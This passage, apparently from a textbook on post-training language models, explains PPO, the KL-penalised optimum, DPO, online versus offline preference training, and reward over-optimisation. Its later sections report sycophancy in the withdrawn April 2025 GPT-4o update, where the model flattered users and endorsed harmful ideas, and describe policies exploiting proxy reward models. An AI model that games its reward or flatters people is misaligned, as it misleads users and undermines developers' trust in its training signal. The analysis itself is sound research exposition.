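InstructGPT used $\epsilon=0.2$. If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it and its advantage is positive, raising that probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 does not increase it further either. But if an update has moved the probability of a token with a positive advantage the wrong way, to 0.07 for example, the minimum in the formula preserves the gradient, so training can correct the error. Probabilities can still move past the clipping limits, because updates for other tokens change the same network.

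Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with clipping averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. Their KL penalty measured distance from the previous policy, whereas the one in RLHF measures distance from the frozen reference model. The RLHF penalty therefore limits the total change over training, while clipping restrains the change within each batch.

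### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution for a single prompt. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Putting this expression for $r(y)$ into the objective cancels the reference model:

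$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for multi-step trajectories.

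For the three responses above, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ with $\beta=1$ | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| New probability with $\beta=1$ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Weight with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.70 | 1.85 | 20.17 |
| New probability with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

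With $\beta=1$, a policy that always gave response C would receive a reward of 3 and a penalty of $\log 20$, or about 3, for a net of about zero. The optimal policy receives a smaller reward, about 1.55, but its penalty is 0.68, for a net of about 0.87.

If we add a response D with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of zero, its weight is $0\times e^{10}=0$, so its new probability is also zero, as it would be for any finite reward. If D instead started with a probability of one in a million, the optimum with $\beta=1$ would give it about 0.9%. Training would probably never reach that optimum, because a policy that writes eight responses to a prompt is very unlikely to sample D even once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes this failure in a model that was learning to search. All its search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format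 check and the reward stayed flat. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write valid queries, and the same reward then began to work.

The formula describes the optimal policy, but developers usually stop training before reaching it. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward advantage of 1 would multiply a response's relative probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, which suggests that the finished model was far from its optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. The number of updates may therefore have limited how far InstructGPT moved from its starting point as much as the penalty did.

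### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result so the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) propose treating the optimum as a Bayesian posterior.

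A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so we subtract 3 from each of the three rewards, which leaves the optimum unchanged. With $\beta=1$, the likelihoods become 0.05, 0.14 and 1. If we sample responses from the reference model and show them to a judge who accepts A 5% of the time, B 14% and C always, the accepted responses will be 29% A, 29% B and 42% C, as in the table. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the likelihoods, as if each response had to pass the same judge twice.

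Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A model asked for a story would tell everyone the same one. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, because maximising reward alone makes the model's output degenerate, while methods that only minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help choosing settings such as $\beta$.

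Conditioning on success also led Decision Transformer to favour lucky gambles. RLHF avoids that problem because a reward model always gives the same score to the same text. When rewards are random, however, the KL-penalised objective and conditioning on success give actions different weights. In the earlier choice between a safe 1 and a 5% chance of 10, the KL-penalised objective weights each action by the exponential of its *average* reward. With $\beta=1$, that is $e^{0.5}\approx1.6$ for the gamble and $e^1\approx2.7$ for the safe action. The imaginary judge sees the outcome of each attempt, so conditioning on acceptance averages the exponentials instead, which gives the gamble a weight of about 1,100. The Bayesian reading therefore fits single replies better than tasks in which the environment responds unpredictably.

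### What raters preferred and what the model lost

Raters preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some well-chosen examples. In the result that drew most attention, raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

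This comparison may have favored InstructGPT in two ways. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, and the raters were the same people whose preferences the reward model had learned to predict. Ouyang and colleagues checked both and found that the results changed little on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, or when contractors who had supplied no training data did the rating.

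Some of the improvement concerned accuracy. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But the models also lost ground on older benchmarks. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter versions, without examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | After PPO with pre-training text |
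|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that require reasoning about a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (%) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the effect of a remedy used in the standard InstructGPT models. During PPO, the researchers also kept training the network to predict ordinary pre-training text, which recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation. It helped little on DROP, where the model with supervised fine-tuning alone already scored far below GPT-3. The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model, raising $\beta$ a hundredfold and measuring the distance from GPT-3 itself, but the losses in benchmark performance remained and the reward fell sharply.

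### One prompt, one response

Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a bandit, in which each episode has one customer prompt, one response and one score. Nobody follows the response's advice, runs its code or sends the email it drafts, and the user never replies.

The raters in the robot experiments also gave only opinions, but they had watched what the robot did in a physics simulator. InstructGPT's raters had only text to judge. They were not the customers who wrote the prompts, and they could not see what a response would be used for. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request to look up "cowboy" on Google and return the results. The model had no way to run a search, and a rater comparing two lists of results could only judge which looked more like a good answer.

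The instructions to raters also shaped the reward. During training, the researchers asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, though they reversed this order for the final evaluations. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there is no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility and the reward model had learned to score cautious wording highly. The training did not include a test with a real pumpkin, which would have penalised the vague answer.

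### RLHF in the training pipelines of 2026

Developers still use rewards from human preferences, but usually as one stage among several, and often not for tasks that a program can check. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by a short period of reinforcement learning. The developers prefer verifiable rewards where an objective check exists, and use a learned reward model for prompts without a clear correct answer. Mellum 2's developers left out RLHF entirely. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check the responses to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, so they could avoid the noise of a reward model. *What Broke & Why* also notes that training for reasoning and multi-step tasks often skips preference tuning.

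Developers who still use RLHF may rely on human judgements collected by others. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage but uses no new human labels. It takes prompts from a public dataset and scores the model's responses with an openly available reward model, subtracting points from responses that are too long. Companies that run large services tend to keep collecting new judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly update the preference data and reward models, an approach supported by the Pong experiment.

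Other developers train on comparisons without a reward model. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a small language model to imitate a larger one, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to stored pairs of responses, and then uses reinforcement learning.

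## Direct Preference Optimization and learning without a separate reward model

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage needed four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the same kind of comparisons but needs only the policy and the reference model, and samples no responses during training. DPO treats a whole response as one action. It learns from a stored set of comparisons, so it is offline in the same sense as Decision Transformer.

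### From the optimum to a loss

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised optimum, rearranged as before to give the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it exactly. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt. When we subtract one reward from the other, the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

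$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two networks can compute. DPO adjusts the policy so that this formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l),\qquad \hat r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

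where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the values of $\hat r$ for the chosen and the rejected response. This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\hat r$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the *implicit reward*.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one is about 0.37 times as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The formula predicts that a rater would choose the first response with probability $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 57%, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log ratios are 0, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is about 0.69.

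The gradient shows what one update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.43 in the example but only 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

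Dropping $Z(x)$ does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. The three responses in the InstructGPT example had rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta=1$, their implicit rewards under the optimal policy are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13. All three are lower than the original rewards by $\log Z$, so every comparison between them is unchanged.

### First results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores.

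GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to ones written by people about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on, beating the reference summaries 36% of the time to PPO's 26%. The researchers had barely tuned DPO's settings, which made the result more attractive to people who had struggled with PPO.

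### Logits as a Q-function

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum, with one term per token. *From r to Q* interprets these terms by rederiving DPO in the token-level decision process.

The derivation uses a *Q-function*. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy. With a KL penalty, that policy is

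$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model turns its logits, the raw numbers it computes for each token, into probabilities in the same way. If $\beta=1$ and the only two possible tokens have Q-values of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Any language model's logits are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward, though perhaps not a useful one.

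Appending a token always leads to exactly one next state. The Q-value of a token is then its own reward, plus a term for the reference model, plus the value of the state that follows:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Combining this with the formula for the policy gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

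The right-hand side has the same form as the surprise that PPO calculates at each token. When we add these terms over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. In the PPO example, the surprises of −0.6, 1.4 and 0.2 added up to 1.0, which was the final score of 2 minus the first value estimate of 1.0. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when we compare them, as $Z(x)$ did, and we get the DPO loss.

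A DPO model can therefore be used to calculate an implicit reward for each token, although raters judged only complete responses. In one example from *From r to Q*, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a \$38,000 salary offer and changed it to mention a \$250,000 offer and a management position. The model gave low implicit rewards to the words containing these errors. The evidence consists of a few such examples, and the token rewards are not a record of what raters objected to, because many ways of dividing a reward among tokens lead to the same totals and the same best policy.

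Another consequence is that searching for a probable response is equivalent to searching for one with a high reward. Beam search with five candidates improved the win rates of DPO summaries by 10–15% over ordinary sampling. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell.

The cancellation depends on deterministic transitions. If the environment responds at random, $V^*(s_{t+1})$ becomes an average over possible next states, while the next term in the sum subtracts the value of the state that actually occurred. The difference between the two is due to chance and does not cancel. Suppose a model working at a terminal issues the same download command in two rollouts, and the server is down in one of them. A rater prefers the successful rollout, although the model's actions were identical in both. If the loss covers only those actions, the margin is zero whatever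 the policy, so DPO gives each rollout a 50% chance of being preferred. If the loss also covers the server's output, training makes the model more likely to predict that the server works, without changing how often it does. *From r to Q* suggests using DPO for models that browse the web, but its proof covers only tasks with deterministic transitions.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

These token rewards can also help PPO, which ordinarily receives the reward model's score only at the last token. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Reinforced Token Optimization, which first trains a DPO model on the stored comparisons, then uses that model's implicit token rewards to train a policy with PPO on fresh responses.

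With $\beta=0.1$, a token that has probability 0.2 under the DPO model and 0.1 under the reference model has an implicit reward of $0.1\log 2$, or about 0.07. If the DPO model halved the token's probability, the reward would be about −0.07. These per-token rewards give PPO feedback throughout a response rather than only at the end. Zhong and colleagues report that the method outperformed both PPO and DPO on dialogue.

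It is less obvious why PPO should improve on the DPO model that supplies its rewards. If PPO used only these rewards, with a KL penalty of the same weight $\beta$, its optimal policy would be the DPO model itself. Doubling the weight of the rewards would square the factor by which each response's relative probability changes from the reference model. To aim for a better model than the DPO model, designers must weight the rewards and the penalty differently or add another reward.

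### When the preferred response becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. With β = 0.1, log ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin (0.3) and loss (0.55) as log ratios of +2 and −1. But in the first case, the preferred response has fallen to 37% of its original probability, and the rejected one to about 2%.

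Researchers have often observed such falls during training. They are likely when developers make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which is common practice. *From r to Q* points out that the average log ratio over the reference model's own responses equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If the reference model already imitates the preferred responses closely, DPO can only make them less probable on average.

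The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be better or worse. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fall can be desirable when the stored pairs contain only mediocre responses, because a network that generalises well can then shift probability to better responses outside the data. Without such generalisation, DPO can make bad responses more likely.

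*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can make a language model less safe even when it is used to train the model to refuse unsafe requests. In the paper's experiments, DPO moved probability from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two responses are too similar. Suppose both responses in a pair refuse a request, and a rater prefers the politer one. Lowering the probability of the ruder refusal can also lower that of the politer one, because the network represents them similarly, and compliance may become more probable. The paper measures this similarity using the network's internal vectors, and removing the most similar pairs prevented the failure.

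*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how badly DPO can misplace probability. The reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability 0. A policy that gives 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third therefore has the lowest possible loss, although nobody evaluated the third. PPO's KL penalty rules out this policy because the reference model gives the third response no probability.

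Real language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was absent from the comparisons. The learned reward model also overrated responses outside its data, but the KL penalty, computed on PPO's own samples, limited the effect of these errors.

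### Stored responses against fresh ones

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks. Besides ordinary DPO, they tested an iterative version that repeatedly samples responses from the model, labels them, and trains on the new pairs. For dialogue and safety, a learned reward model supplied the labels. For APPS, a collection of programming problems, they ran the programs against test cases to get both the labels for iterative DPO and the rewards for PPO.

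| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, harder programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

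In direct comparisons of dialogue responses, GPT-4 chose PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. On CodeContests, a model trained with DPO on stored correct and incorrect programs wrote many meaningless fragments of code. The programming results in the table come from a 34-billion-parameter model. On APPS, PPO did not help a 7-billion-parameter model either. The model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems after supervised fine-tuning and 29.4% after PPO.

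DPO was also sensitive to the match between the starting model and the comparison data. In one safety experiment, only 55.4% of the DPO-trained model's responses were safe when the starting model had been trained on a different dataset from the comparisons. Fine-tuning the starting model first on safe responses from the comparison dataset raised the share to 71.8%.

These results seem to contradict those of Rafailov and colleagues, perhaps because PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings. With a small batch of 64 responses, the PPO model solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the share it solved before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% by rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. A comparison with a poorly tuned PPO could therefore easily favour DPO.

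DPO and PPO differ in both their update rule and the source of their responses, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the update rule fixed and varied the source of the responses. It used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log ratios towards a set target. The offline version trained on stored pairs of responses, and the online version trained on fresh responses from the current policy. A preference model trained on the stored pairs ranked the fresh responses.

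On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), the online version generally performed better than the offline version at the same KL distance from the starting model, and its best result was higher. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the final evaluation used another preference model rather than people, and the policies were not state-of-the-art models.

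Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) ran a similar test with DPO itself on Reddit summaries. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The reward model had started from the same network as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. The online and offline versions used identical settings and the same number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10–12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

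### Why fresh responses help

The last result is puzzling because all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the stored pairs, so using it to score newly sampled responses cannot add more. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training reach the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The observed gap must therefore come from something this idealised account leaves out.

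Song and colleagues compare DPO with online RLHF in terms of coverage, the extent to which the data includes the responses a policy might give. They prove that DPO needs data covering every possible policy to guarantee a good result, whereas online RLHF needs data covering only policies near the reference model. The difference comes from how the two methods control KL divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires sampling from the policy, as online RLHF does. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on stored responses, so other responses can make the divergence infinite without changing the DPO loss.

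Song and colleagues' HyPO, a remedy based on this account, keeps DPO's loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on newly generated responses, which need no labels. It outperformed DPO on Reddit summaries and general chat benchmarks, and for the summaries it also stayed closer to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap, but note that adding a KL penalty to DPO does not fully close it.

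Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because the stored data was too narrow or its responses too poor, and found neither explanation convincing. Neither larger policies nor a different type of loss removed the gap. Their offline policies were better than the online ones at identifying which of two responses people preferred, but wrote worse responses. The most reliable way to improve offline training was to use stored responses similar to those of the starting model, which makes the data resemble the first stage of online training. They conclude that sampling from the current policy is itself essential.

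Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion does not explain how fresh samples help when their labels contain nothing new. They suggest that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model has to recognise a good finished summary, whereas DPO has to learn a Q-function, which predicts from each unfinished summary how good the final one will be. Online training can learn to judge summaries first, then use computation to find a policy whose summaries score well.

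Several of their measurements fit this explanation. Reward models that scored the whole summary predicted human choices better than DPO models did, although both started from the same network and were trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for fresh samples barely helped, so the amount of additional training data does not seem to be the main cause.

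They also tested tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, another round of online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. This result also fits the coverage explanation, because stored data can cover far more of the possible two-word summaries than of the longer ones. The researchers then rewarded ordinary summaries for sharing words, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary to score responses accurately, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task. This second test supports their explanation more strongly because the summaries were of normal length, but all the evidence comes from summarisation.

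This applies differently when a program checks the responses. A reward model's score for a new summary depends on old human judgements, but running a new program against test cases can provide information that the stored data lacks. In Xu and colleagues' APPS experiment, both iterative DPO and PPO had this information, but only PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore depended on how training used the feedback as well as on having access to it.

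### Choosing a method in practice

DPO on stored pairs takes the least computation of these methods, and its results depend most on whether the pairs resemble what the model would write. Developers can follow it with reinforcement learning, as in the 2026 pipeline for Limite 1B. On-policy DPO also requires sampling and labelling responses, but it still avoids a value function. It suits tasks where a reward model or another judge can rank responses but no program can check them. It improved on ordinary DPO in the dialogue and summarisation experiments. When a program can check every response, developers can skip comparisons and go straight to reinforcement learning, as Mellum 2's developers did.

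## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and rewards based on user approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. Part of the training reward came from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below a response. Unlike InstructGPT's hired raters, the people giving this feedback were the ones talking to the model.

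### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two explanations, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. The longer post describes training much like InstructGPT's, except that the reward combines several signals with different weights, including whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Users have not rated the new responses written during training, so the approval signal presumably came from a model that predicts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI does not describe this step.

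The update combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a user presents a bad business plan. An honest response scores 2 on the primary reward and 0 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 1 and 1.5. If approval has a weight of 0.5, the honest response has the higher total reward, 2 to 1.75. If the weight rises to 1, the flattering response has the higher total, 2.5 to 2, even though the honest response still scores higher on the primary reward.

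Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it either. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

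OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Outside accounts confirm the behaviour and the withdrawal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and of support for delusions and destructive ideas. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model endorsing harmful ideas. The explanation of the cause, however, comes only from OpenAI. Neither of its posts gives the weights of the reward signals or compares the model with one trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In the first post, which the programmer and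 blogger Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It described several changes acting together only in the second post.

### How a policy finds a reward model's errors

Training on approval can go wrong even if people's judgements are sound. A reward model scores some bad responses too highly, and reinforcement learning then makes those responses more frequent along with the good ones. This is called *over-optimisation*, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

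Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score.

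They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the network unchanged, samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score, measured as a gain over the start:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

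The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors outweigh it. The second formula peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where its derivative is zero. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7, returns to its starting value when $d$ is about 7.4, and then turns negative. The proxy score keeps rising, eventually roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

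Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the scores. If the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for noise. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score. Noise alone would slow the improvement in the gold score without reversing it. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it has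 stopped helping.

In one of their examples, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model made a mistake here too, scoring that answer at 0.55, above the sponge.

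Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty again worked like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new judgements during training should help more. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each round, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$, provided the constants stay the same and the rounds' distances can be added together.

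DPO omits the reward model but still has the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons.

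These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. That second gap seems more relevant to GPT-4o. If the model had only exploited errors in predicted approval, users should have disliked its responses, but those in the A/B test seemed to like them.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

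Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what people prefer when they compare responses. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict the raters' choices and was correct for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset.

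Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. To make the test demanding, Sharma and colleagues chose each response that agreed with the user from 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these persuasive responses above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder.

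During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to users' preferences and repeated their mistakes, but best-of-$n$ sampling with the same preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

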